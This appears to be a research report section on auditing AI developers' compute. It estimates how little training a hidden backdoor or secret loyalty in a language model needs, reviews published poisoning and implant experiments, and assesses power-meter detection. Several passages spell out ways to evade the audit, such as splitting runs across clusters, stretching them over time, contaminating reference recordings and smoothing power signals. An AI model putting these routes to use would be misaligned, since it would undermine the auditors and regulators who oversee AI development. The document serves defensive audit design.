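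I think the greatest practical weakness of compute accounting is that it has to cover poorly documented work. The final run of a major model is probably the best-documented job in the company, but much of the remaining research consists of short jobs that somebody tried and abandoned. The auditor still has to account for the chip time those jobs used, even if nobody remembers what they were for.

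Chan and colleagues expect frontier companies to track their compute carefully, since they have to manage costs and reserve hardware months ahead for pretraining. They think the main difficulty is sorting the use into categories. They suggest software that labels each job when someone submits it, and a second program that labels the logs of AI agents and chats. These labels would make the account quicker to prepare, but a label such as "experiment" is still the developer's own description and needs checking.

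The totals have grown since 2024. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025, and estimated that running its models cost about $4 billion between August and December of that year. On those figures, research and serving each cost roughly $800 million a month by late 2025. OpenAI has since committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If the auditor's percentage error stays the same, the amount of compute they are uncertain about also triples.

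Operations used for serving are hard to convert to chip-hours because a developer may run its chips well below their most efficient speed to give users quick replies. If utilisation is 5% when the auditor assumes 10%, the work takes twice as many chip-hours as expected. Customers' payments are a partly independent check on how much the developer served to them. No such check exists for use by the company's own staff and research agents. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking this internal use separately because it may grow as AI does more of the research.

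Shared machines complicate the account further. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. The owner and the tenant could both count the same chip-hour, or each could attribute it to the other and leave it unexplained. An auditor needs the dates of each lease and the serial numbers of the machines it covers, and should count every chip-hour once.

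### Scheduler logs, chip telemetry and invoices

The auditor can measure total use in several ways, which produce different figures even when everyone is honest. One rented machine with eight chips has a capacity of 192 chip-hours per day.

| Record | What it measures | Chip-hours in the example | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Time the developer paid for | 192 | Does not show whether anything ran |
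| Scheduler log | Time assigned to jobs | 160 | Omits work that somebody started without the scheduler |
| Chip telemetry | Time in which the chips were active | 150 | Does not show what the work was for |

Telemetry is the data a chip reports about its own operation, such as activity, memory use and temperature. In this example, the chips were active for 130 of the 160 hours assigned to jobs, and for 20 of the 32 hours when the scheduler had assigned them nothing.

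Those 20 hours could be a secret run, but the auditor can't tell from the totals, because the 150 active hours are fewer than the 160 assigned. The auditor has to compare the records chip by chip and hour by hour. Even then, a secret job that ran during the 160 assigned hours would look like part of the approved work.

For total capacity, the auditor should start from the invoice, or from purchase records if the developer owns the machines. The scheduler log links hours to particular jobs and people, which the invoice and telemetry don't. Telemetry is the only one of the three that can reveal work run outside the scheduler, but it is easy to misread. One common metric measures the share of time a chip was running any program, so a chip can show 100% while performing a small fraction of the operations it could perform at its peak.

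Telemetry and scheduler logs also usually come from software the developer controls. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could certify how much compute went into training a model. This would require new hardware. Power and current meters, covered in a later section, could check the operator's readings without it.

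### The error that European rules allow

The European Commission lets developers use any method to estimate the training compute they report, as long as they judge the result to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure and document their assumptions and uncertainties. One reason for this wide margin is that developers sometimes have to make the estimate before training has finished.

For a reported 10^25 FLOP, the margin is 3 × 10^24 in either direction, nearly three times the estimated compute for pretraining Olmo 3 32B. This tolerance applies to official reports, and a developer's internal figures could be much more accurate. The reports are meant to establish whether a model is above the Act's thresholds, and a 30% error often doesn't change that result.

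Even if the reported figure were exact, an auditor could not use it to reconcile declared work with total capacity, because it leaves out much of what the chips did.

| Work | In the EU estimate for the largest models | In the chip-hour balance |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's weights | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including discarded samples | Yes | Yes |
| Training other models that the developer merged into this one | Yes | Yes, once, in the period when it took place |
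| Evaluations and safety testing | Not required | Yes |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Not required | Yes |
| Training separate models to score answers | Not required | Yes |
| Repeated calculations that save memory | Not required | Yes |

Anyone who compared a company's EU reports with its total capacity would therefore find an enormous gap, even if the company had hidden nothing.

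### How the errors add up

Every entry in the balance has its own error. Suppose the auditor in the earlier example uses the cautious 45% utilisation figure and can measure experiments and serving to within 5%, idle time to within 20% and failures to within 25%. The possible errors are 1.05, 0.48, 0.60 and 0.30 million chip-hours.

If these errors were honest and independent, they would partly cancel out. The usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 1.3 million. But a dishonest developer can push every entry in the same direction by exaggerating its experiments, user requests, idle time and crashes. Against such a developer, the auditor should add the errors, which gives 2.4 million.

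After adding the unexplained remainder of 2.33 million chip-hours, the auditor cannot rule out an undeclared run of about 4.8 million chip-hours, or 11% of the cluster's capacity. At 45% utilisation, such a run could train a second model with more than three quarters of the declared model's compute. Timing a replay of the declared run would be a good first step in reducing this uncertainty. If the replay showed that utilisation had been 35%, the remainder would fall to 0.56 million chip-hours, and experiments would become the largest source of uncertainty.

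## How much compute a hidden fine-tuning run needs, compared with the accounting error

In the 20,000-chip example, an auditor who allowed for every error could not rule out an undeclared run that used 11% of the cluster's capacity. How serious that is depends on how much compute a hidden fine-tuning run needs. Published experiments suggest that a simple or narrow implant needs very little. Nobody knows how much compute a broad loyalty would need, and an auditor is likely to detect one from compute totals only if it needs a great deal.

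### From tokens to accelerator-hours

The European Commission's approximation of six operations per weight and token works for fine-tuning as well as pretraining. The forward pass accounts for two of the six because each weight multiplies one number and adds the result to a sum. The backward pass does a similar calculation twice, once to work out how the weights should change and once to carry the error back to the previous layer. Many large models send each token through only some of their weights, and only these active parameters count:

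training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, calls this the parameter-based approach. Dividing the result by the chips' speed gives the accelerator-hours, as before.

Take a model with 200 billion active parameters, on chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Training on one token takes 1.2 × 10^12 operations, so ten million tokens take

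(1.2 × 10^12 × 10^7) ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 30,000 seconds

or about 8 accelerator-hours, where one accelerator-hour is an hour on one AI chip. The run would finish much sooner than that. At 16 bytes per weight, training all 200 billion weights requires 3.2 terabytes of memory, or at least 40 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and 40 chips would do the work in under 13 minutes.

The assumed speed, about 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak, is fairly fast. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and less for reinforcement learning. At 15%, the ten million tokens take about 22 accelerator-hours, and at 5% they take 67. Training only an adapter saves about a third of the arithmetic, because the frozen weights need no gradients of their own. None of these corrections changes the result by a factor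 of ten, and a small run and the accounting error differ by far more than that.

### Three runs on a fleet of 100,000 chips

A fleet of 100,000 chips offers 72 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month, so an error of 1% is 720,000 accelerator-hours.

| Run | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Accelerator-hours | Share of the month | Time per chip in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 million | 1.2 × 10^19 | 8 | 0.00001% | 0.3 seconds |
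| Medium | 10 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 8,300 | 0.012% | 5 minutes |
| Large campaign | 830 billion | 10^24 | 694,000 | 0.96% | 7 hours |

All three fit inside the error, though the large campaign barely does. It would use about as much compute as pretraining Olmo 3 32B, and would probably consist of many runs. The auditor would have to measure the fleet's work to well within 1% to notice it in the monthly total, and the causes of error already described make that accuracy unlikely. In the earlier example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP, repeated calculations alone could leave 5 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained, enough for five large campaigns.

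The biggest developers have far more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The lowest of its five estimates, for SpaceXAI, was 615,000. On a fleet the size of OpenAI's, 1% of a month's compute is 12.5 million accelerator-hours, enough for eighteen large campaigns.

### Smaller fleets and shorter periods

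The same runs are much easier to see at a small developer, or in the accounts of a single cluster.

| Chips | Accelerator-hours per month | 1% error | Medium run | Large campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,740,000 | 1.25 billion | 12.5 million | 0.0007% | 0.06% |
| 100,000 | 72 million | 720,000 | 0.012% | 0.96% |
| 1,000 | 720,000 | 7,200 | 1.2% | 96% |
| 64 | 46,080 | 461 | 18% | 15 months of full capacity |

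A developer with 1,000 chips could not hide the large campaign, and the medium run would slightly exceed the error. The small run would escape notice at every cluster size in the table. On the 64-chip cluster, it uses 0.02% of the month's capacity. Even if the auditor accounted for each day separately, the run would use only about half a percent of a day's capacity. The job matching described earlier is a better way to find it.

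An auditor of a large fleet could try to gain the same advantage by dividing the fleet into 100 clusters of 1,000 chips and balancing each cluster's compute accounts separately. The medium run would then appear as a 1.2% excess in one cluster. But if the typical random error for a cluster is 1%, about twelve of the 100 clusters would show an excess at least that large by chance. A developer could also split the run among ten clusters, which would reduce the excess to 0.12% in each.

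Shorter accounting periods help more with detecting the large campaign. On 10,000 chips, a tenth of the fleet, it would last just under three days. It would make up about 1% of the compute in a monthly account, but up to 10% in a daily one. A developer could respond by running the campaign on 1,000 chips for 29 days, which would keep it to 1% of each day's compute.

### How much training published implants took

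Most of the published implants are closer to the small run than to the medium one. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a 70-billion-weight model on either 6,000 conversations or 40,000 documents for each hidden behaviour, in a single pass. They then trained the model further not to confess. Lamerton and Roger trained a model to have a narrow loyalty to a politician, using about 1.35 passes through 60,237 conversations.

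In their diluted versions, Lamerton and Roger kept the number of exposures to harmful examples at roughly 48,000 and added ordinary conversations. At the lowest concentration, 3.125%, this implies about 1.5 million conversations in total. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5% of the test conversations designed to trigger it.

Two experiments added harmful text to pretraining data. Souly, Rando and colleagues ran the 250-document experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned up to 0.1% of 100 billion tokens so that the models would run an attacker's command after they were turned into agents (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026).

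The table shows estimates of the compute needed for the same amounts of training on the assumed 200-billion-parameter model. The estimates use the reported token counts for the two pretraining experiments and assume an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation or document for the others. The AuditBench figures exclude the stage that trained models not to confess.

| Implant | Size of models tested (weights) | Tokens | Accelerator-hours on the assumed model |
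|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | 0.6 to 13 billion | 420,000 | 0.35 |
| Hidden behaviour learned from conversations (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 70 billion | 6 million | 5 |
| Hidden behaviour learned from documents (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 70 billion | 40 million | 33 |
| Narrow loyalty (Lamerton and Roger) | 1.5 to 32 billion | 81 million | 68 |
| Running an attacker's command (Hu and colleagues) | 0.6 to 4 billion | 100 million | 83 |
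| Narrow loyalty, most diluted data (Lamerton and Roger) | 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 1,300 |

If the conversations averaged 5,000 tokens, the last estimate would rise to about 6,400 accelerator-hours, still less than the medium run. Diluting the data makes the harmful examples harder for a reader to find, but here it multiplies the compute by about nineteen. An attacker could easily find that much compute on a fleet of 100,000 chips.

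The estimates also assume that a 200-billion-parameter model would need as many examples as the smaller models did. No experiment in the table tested a model that large, but the results so far suggest it would not need more. Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes on the same data, and the loyalty appeared about equally often in each. Hu and colleagues found that a fixed amount of harmful text had more effect on larger models. With one kind of trigger, the smallest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of test prompts, compared with 92.7% for the largest.

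### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase when their training text included 250 harmful documents, but the attack failed with 100. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, while Banerjee and Aarne's account implies 287,000. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

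Souly and colleagues found that the success of poisoning depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. Before this experiment, researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage, which would make larger models harder to poison. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar result from 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights. The model never learned the hidden behaviour, an unauthorised use of a software tool, from fewer than 750 harmful examples, but the behaviour became common from about 1,000, whatever their share of the data.

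Such an attack needs no extra run, which is its worst feature for an auditor. Pretraining the largest of these models takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP by the approximation above, or roughly 14,000 accelerator-hours. The harmful documents account for 82 seconds of that, and if they replace other text, the total doesn't change. Even a perfect compute account would show no discrepancy, so the auditor would have to find the documents in the dataset inventory.

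However, the result applies to a very simple behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not show 250 documents could install a complex policy in a frontier model. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data, and whether their backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

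Hu and colleagues partly fill that gap. Their backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on clean data, but 2,500 documents had a very weak effect. With a second, less effective kind of trigger, the largest model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% when harmful text made up 0.1% of the corpus. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run. The command was also a fixed string, and Hu and colleagues say it is still unknown whether behaviour that a model can't memorise would last as well.

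### Trials, data generation and testing

The estimates so far cover one successful run by someone who already knew what would work. A real attacker would probably need trial runs, would have to produce the training data, and would want to test the result. If this extra work took enough compute, it might show up in the totals even though the final run alone would not.

Denain and Wu's figures give a rough idea of how much more that could be. OpenAI's research compute cost about ten times as much as its final runs. Spending is a suitable measure here because it follows the hours a company pays for more closely than the operations its chips perform. Applying the same ratio to the three hidden runs gives:

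| Run | Accelerator-hours with preparation | Share of a month on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 87 | 0.0001% |
| Medium | 87,000 | 0.12% |
| Large campaign | 7.2 million | 10% |

Only the large campaign uses more compute than a 1% accounting error would hide. If the same work were spread over a year instead of a month, it would use 0.8% of the fleet's capacity and again fall within the error.

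The ratio may also be too high for this purpose. Frontier companies spend heavily on finding out which ideas work, and Denain and Wu suggest that a follower could skip much of that. Their evidence is inconclusive, since MiniMax's figures fit the idea and Z.ai's do not. An attacker building on published research would be such a follower, and could run early trials on small models. By the approximation above, a trial on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 1/29 of the compute of the same trial on the 200-billion-parameter model.

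Generating the data could take more accelerator time than training on it. Generating 60 million tokens needs only forward passes, but chips usually run much less efficiently when generating text than when training. At 5% utilisation, the 200-billion-parameter model would need about 135 accelerator-hours, twice the estimate for training the narrow loyalty. If the attacker threw away nine conversations for every one kept, it would need about 1,350 accelerator-hours.

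Much of this work doesn't have to run on the developer's chips. Lamerton and Roger used other companies' models to write their conversations and judge the results, and the main tests alone required more than 34,000 calls to the judging model. If an attacker did the same, that work would not appear in the developer's compute account, although the network records might show the traffic.

Trial runs therefore give little reason to expect that an auditor could detect a small implant from the compute totals, but they do make good job records more useful. Twenty trials on company machines would leave twenty sets of job entries, data reads and saved weights, and the auditor would need to notice only one set.

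### A loyalty that exercises judgement

All the implants in the table are narrow compared with the kind of loyalty that most worries Banerjee and Aarne. A model with that loyalty would work out for itself how to advance its principal's interests in situations nobody planned for. Banerjee and Aarne consider simple backdoors feasible already, but they judged that the models available when they wrote lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for this more sophisticated loyalty. They thought models might acquire these in the near future.

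Some evidence suggests that more complex behaviours need more training. Lamerton and Roger trained a narrow loyalty and an ordinary backdoor with the same setup. The backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000 and appeared only 70% of the time. They attribute the difference to the complexity of the behaviour. However, a larger model learned one of the AuditBench behaviours, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, from 6,000 conversations, only half of which demonstrated it. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how the amount of training grows with the breadth of a loyalty.

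Any estimate of how much training a broad loyalty needs is therefore conjecture. Instilling one could take far more data, because the model has to learn when to act on the loyalty, when to behave normally and how to keep the loyalty through later training. But a capable model might infer much of this from a general description of whom it serves, in which case it could need less data than expected.

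The step from the backdoor to the narrow loyalty multiplied the number of examples by about 67. A deliberately high guess is that a broad loyalty would need another increase of that size. Training it into the 200-billion-parameter model would then take around 4,600 accelerator-hours, or 0.006% of a month on 100,000 chips. Two such increases would bring the total to about 300,000 accelerator-hours, which is still within a 1% error. If preparation took another ten times as much, the project would use about 3 million. An auditor could see that in the accounts if it all happened in one month, but over a year it would be less than 0.4% of the fleet's capacity.

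## Checking the operator's records with power and current meters

Most of the records behind a compute account come from software that the developer controls. Because every calculation uses electricity, an auditor can put a meter on the power cable and take readings without relying on that software. Researchers have used such readings to estimate how much computation ran and to identify what kind it was. Identifying the kind of computation looks more promising for detecting a small fine-tuning run, which may leave a distinctive pattern even if it uses a tiny share of the energy.

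### Why measure outside the chip

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine built-in telemetry readings, such as power draw and clock speed, once a second on nine types of GPU. Their software used only these readings to distinguish training from other work, with 98.2% accuracy. The method works only if the readings are genuine, and someone who controls the machines could invent them or replay readings from an approved job while running a different one. Rahman and Tajdari therefore want hardware that protects the readings inside the chip, signs them on their way to the auditor and confirms that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

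An outside meter makes most of that unnecessary. One such meter is a current probe, a coil that clamps around a supply cable and picks up the magnetic field of the current. Auditors could fit these devices to existing machines, but would have to seal them against tampering. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors may need to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

A few standard electricity meters can cover a whole data centre, but their readings include cooling, networking and ordinary processors. Measuring each AI chip separately is more accurate, but may require thousands of measuring devices and changes to the servers. A company's own power readings can also be wrong. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster of 83,000 GPUs in which the racks' power supplies consistently reported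 more power than the racks used. The engineers corrected the figures with more accurate sensors that each covered several racks. An auditor who relied on the uncorrected figures might have wrongly suspected that computation was missing from the operator's records.

### How much hidden computation a power reading can exclude

An auditor can't work out how many operations a chip performed from its energy use alone, because the energy per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured this variation on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). Changing the number format from 8-bit to 32-bit multiplied the energy per operation by about 13.5. The values being multiplied changed it by up to a further factor of 1.9, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors.

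From this they derived an upper limit on the hidden computation that a power reading can't exclude, as a fraction of the machine's capacity. Suppose the declared work used a fraction *h* of that capacity. The auditor has to accept any energy total that honest work could explain, including the most expensive version of the declared work. If the declared work was in fact cheap, the difference could have paid for something else:

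hidden work ≤ *h* × (*r*_high − *r*_low) ÷ *r*_hidden + *b*

Here *r*_high and *r*_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and *r*_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The term *b* allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power.

Hidden work also has to fit into the capacity that the declared work left free:

hidden work ≤ (1 − *h*) × *γ*

The factor *γ* is the peak speed of the hidden work's number format divided by that of the declared work's format. An A100 can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so *γ* is 2 if somebody hides 8-bit work behind declared 16-bit work.

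The more declared work there is, the more uncertain its energy cost but the less room remains for anything else. The worst case is where the two limits meet. For the A100, the three energy figures were 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and *b* comes to about 0.26. The limits meet when the declared work uses 42% of capacity:

energy: 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16

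spare capacity: (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

The auditor therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most work the chip could have done in the declared format during the period. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work runs in the faster format.

This limit assumes that every quantity takes its least favourable value at once, which may be impossible. To see how much work a real schedule could hide, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of runs that used the same total energy, one with all its work declared and one containing undeclared work. The undeclared work reached 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true worst case for an auditor who knows only the total energy and the number format is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

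More information lowers the upper limit. Each row of this table keeps the conditions of the rows above it:

| What the auditor knows or assumes | Upper limit on hidden work |
|---|---|
| The energy total and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it under the same conditions | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two measured pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
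| The chip was already loaded and running, so its background power varied less | 0.059 |

The second row depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, because a faster clock needs a higher voltage and so more energy per operation. A power meter doesn't show the clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no method for measuring it that an auditor could deploy today. They estimate that without the clock speed, the limit stays near 1 even after a replay. They also assume that the auditor's chips and the developer's differ only slightly in energy per operation. Chips of the same model agreed to within 2 to 3%, but the researchers did not compare different chip models. In the third row, the measured pieces of a language model used about five times as much energy per operation as the hidden work that used the least, which multiplied zeros and computed nothing useful. Other useful work might use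 less energy per operation than the language model pieces did.

Even 0.059 is large compared with a fine-tuning run. Over a 30-day month on a single A100, it amounts to about 4.8 × 10^19 operations, four times the arithmetic in the small run from the previous section. An energy total might help exclude a second large training run, but it can't exclude a small implant.

The result is also hard to extend to a data centre. Kimpson and colleagues measured energy with the chip's own counter, which they trusted as a laboratory instrument. A meter on the power cable would also measure losses in the power supply and perhaps cooling, which adds uncertainty. They give no limit for a whole facility, where the developer could choose how to spread the declared work across chips. The calculation also assumes that the declared work ran, which the auditor would have to confirm by replay or a similar test.

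### Recognising training by its pattern

Answering users (inference) needs only forward passes, while training adds backward passes and optimiser updates. An update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw dips briefly during each one.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) looked for this pattern with a current probe on one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, taking ten million readings per second. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

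Disguised training was harder to recognise. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, each time withholding examples of that disguise from the classifier. It detected at least 99% of recordings for three of them, but only 48 to 88% for the fourth. A separate rule, based on the dip in power during an optimiser update, raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%. Rahman and Tajdari's software, which used the chips' own readings, detected 43 to 87% of the hardest disguised workloads when it had no examples of them.

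Both classifiers learn from examples of training, so an unanticipated disguise can weaken them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes an alternative that needs no examples of forbidden work. The auditor would record the permitted work and later investigate anything that doesn't resemble it.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 running a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current, fitted a model of normal activity to the recordings of declared work alone, and used it to score how unusual each five-second window was. This method flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained training, whether or not the training was disguised.

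Kimpson's continuous monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unusual. On the test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically about three seconds after each began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The false-alarm figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of those 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarms during that half hour of text generation, but a test that short can't rule out a rate of as many as six false alarms an hour. The disguises were not tuned to defeat this monitor, and they did not include the one that had caused the classifiers the most trouble. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, since the monitor also reacted to non-AI work and to a run that calculated updates to the weights and then discarded them.

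### When the reference recordings are wrong

Kimpson's method uses some recordings to learn what declared work looks like and others to set the alarm threshold. If both sets leave out a type of declared work, the auditor will soon notice the false alarms. When Kimpson left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle period.

Other errors produce no warning. When idle time was missing from the first set but present in the second, the software raised the threshold to allow for it. The monitor then missed all 188 hidden episodes but raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to be working. A dishonest developer could cause a similar failure by secretly training while the auditor made the recordings. When training made up about 5% of the windows used to set the threshold, the monitor's detection of one hidden run fell to zero.

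The auditor can test the monitor by running some known training. This would immediately expose the misplaced idle recordings, because with them the monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. It would not expose the 5% contamination, because the monitor still flagged nearly all ordinary training but missed training that ran alongside inference. The auditor therefore needs test cases that closely resemble permitted work, and should watch the reference recordings being made. Those recordings should cover several days, because in one check a monitor using a reference from a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

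### One meter for a whole data centre

A meter at the building's power input would be cheaper than a probe on every chip. When thousands of chips train one model together, they compute at high power and then pause to exchange results, often about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls at the same rate.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this pattern and wrote software to track the rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings. The meter had to take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second. Existing equipment may be too slow. For example, Meta's rack readings average power over a full second, and the system logs them only every few seconds.

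The most effective of eight kinds of disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the software still caught 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, training with this disguise needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. That increase would be a heavy burden for a frontier pretraining run but would hardly matter for a short fine-tuning run.

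The simulation is less relevant to secret loyalties because of how it treats small runs. The run to be detected normally accounted for 90% of the workload's peak power, and four smaller training runs and four fine-tuning runs shared the rest. Because these smaller runs were also present in the innocent cases, Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that background fine-tuning would rarely trigger it. The software could still detect a main run that used only 20% of peak power, but a fine-tuning run on 40 chips would use about 0.04% of the power of a 100,000-chip fleet.

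Companies also smooth out these swings for legitimate reasons, because large, rapid changes in demand can destabilise the electricity grid. At Meta, Ardestani and colleagues ran dummy calculations during the pauses, which removed the training pulses completely and reduced performance by less than 3%. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a rack power supply with batteries that spreads changes lasting milliseconds over thirty seconds or more. A Google method can reduce the swings by 47%, according to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026).

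If batteries do the smoothing, the auditor can move the meter between the batteries and the chips. That won't help with Meta's method, because its dummy calculations run on the chips themselves. A fast probe on a single chip might still pick up finer details, but nobody has shown this. The dummy calculations also use energy, so an auditor who estimates useful computation from the energy total has to allow for them.

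### A developer that trains all day

These experiments mostly separate training from inference, or a large training run from everything else. At an AI developer, training is normal, and the auditor has to separate undeclared training from declared training. How much a meter can contribute depends on what the developer says the chips were doing:

| Declared use of the chips | What undeclared fine-tuning would change | Evidence that a meter could detect it |
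|---|---|---|
| Idle | Power rises well above the idle level | Strong |
| Serving users | Backward passes and optimiser updates appear | Good on single chips, only simulated for a whole building |
| Training a particular model | The length and shape of each step may change | No direct test in these studies |
| Training that same model on other data | Almost nothing | None |

For the third case, Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor work out the expected power pattern of each declared job and treat any chip-hours with a different pattern as unexplained. The auditor could record the expected pattern while replaying part of the declared run. A model of another size, or one trained with larger batches, should take a different time per step. Counting the power dips might also reveal extra updates, as counting steps in the network traffic could.

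This method would be most practical for a pretraining run that lasts for weeks. A developer also runs thousands of short experiments, and the auditor would need a reference for each kind of experiment. Kimpson did not test how well the method works with a longer list of declared work. Baker and colleagues warn that someone might be able to complete a declared job in fewer chip-hours while preserving its expected pattern, which would free the chips for other work.

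The last row of the table shows the most serious gap. If somebody adds an unlisted file to a declared fine-tuning job, the chip performs the same sequence of operations on different numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives "training GPT-2 on different data distributions" as one example of a recognisable activity, which treats changes of data as variations within that activity. In practice, a power meter could not distinguish the 250 malicious documents in the backdoor experiment from any other 250 documents.

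Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their simulated building. Their software would also detect any fine-tuning or small training runs that the rules permit. To tell which run produced a signal, and how large that run was, the auditor would also need the energy total, which has all the uncertainty described above.

### Where meters would still help

Meters are more useful on a cluster that the developer has declared is only for serving users, because any training there would be undeclared. Given how much OpenAI spends on serving, such clusters could make up a large part of a developer's fleet.

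The small run from the previous section would take up to 13 minutes on 40 chips, which is a long time for a monitor that can respond within seconds. If the single-chip results also held for larger models and busier machines, probes on individual chips could catch a run that would not show up in any energy total.

False alarms would be a serious problem across 10,000 chips. At one every 8.8 hours per chip, they would total about 27,000 a day. Fine-tuning a large model usually occupies many chips at once, so the auditor could focus on alarms that coincide across connected machines. But Kimpson tested only one chip, so it is unclear how many false alarms would also coincide.

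The reference recordings would also have to cover everything the serving cluster legitimately does. When Kimpson left prompt-reading out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all prompt-reading. In the simulation of a whole building, five kinds of work that did not train a model but had a rhythm similar to training triggered the software at least 97% of the time. Bulk evaluations might do the same, so the auditor would need job records to find out what caused an alarm.

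The developer should have to commit to a cluster's use in advance. Meta's 83,000-GPU cluster can run either training or inference, and a developer could answer an alarm by saying that the cluster had switched from one to the other. Requiring notice before any switch would rule out that explanation.

Checking chips that the developer has declared idle is even simpler. The A100s in these studies drew 63 to 96 watts when idle and about 370 watts when training at full load, so an ordinary electricity meter on each server could show when the server was busy. The readings would reveal a secret job on an otherwise idle reserved machine and help check the developer's claims about idle time and crashes.

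## When a true and complete history still misses a hidden loyalty

Suppose the audit succeeds: every declared training step happened as described, and no step is missing. The auditor might then reason as follows:

1. The history lists every operation that changed the weights.
2. It describes each operation accurately.
3. An auditor read it and found nothing that would implant a loyalty.
4. Therefore, the model has no secret loyalty.

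A true and complete history can rule out a hidden loyalty only if the auditor would have recognised a step that implanted one. Hashes, replays and power meters support the claim that the history is true and complete, but not the claim that the auditor would have recognised such a step. *Auditability Is Not One Property* points out that an intact log that replays exactly does not certify the mechanism inside the trained network.

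### Harmful examples in a declared dataset

An auditor can miss a hidden loyalty even when they hold the file that contains the harmful data. Xia and colleagues showed with a negative control that replaying the training doesn't help find such data, so someone has to read the file.

The AI monitor that Lamerton and Roger used found some of their harmful conversations by rating each one separately. It could also have compared conversations about different politicians. This would expose a pattern in the original training set, where the assistant encouraged extreme acts that would benefit one politician but refused when the politician was someone else.

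Those examples were openly harmful. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI readers can predict the effect of less obvious data. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets, some harmless and some containing flawed examples that had passed a safety monitor. Each reader saw 100 examples from a dataset and a description of one failure, such as deception or sycophancy, and estimated the chance that training would make that failure more common.

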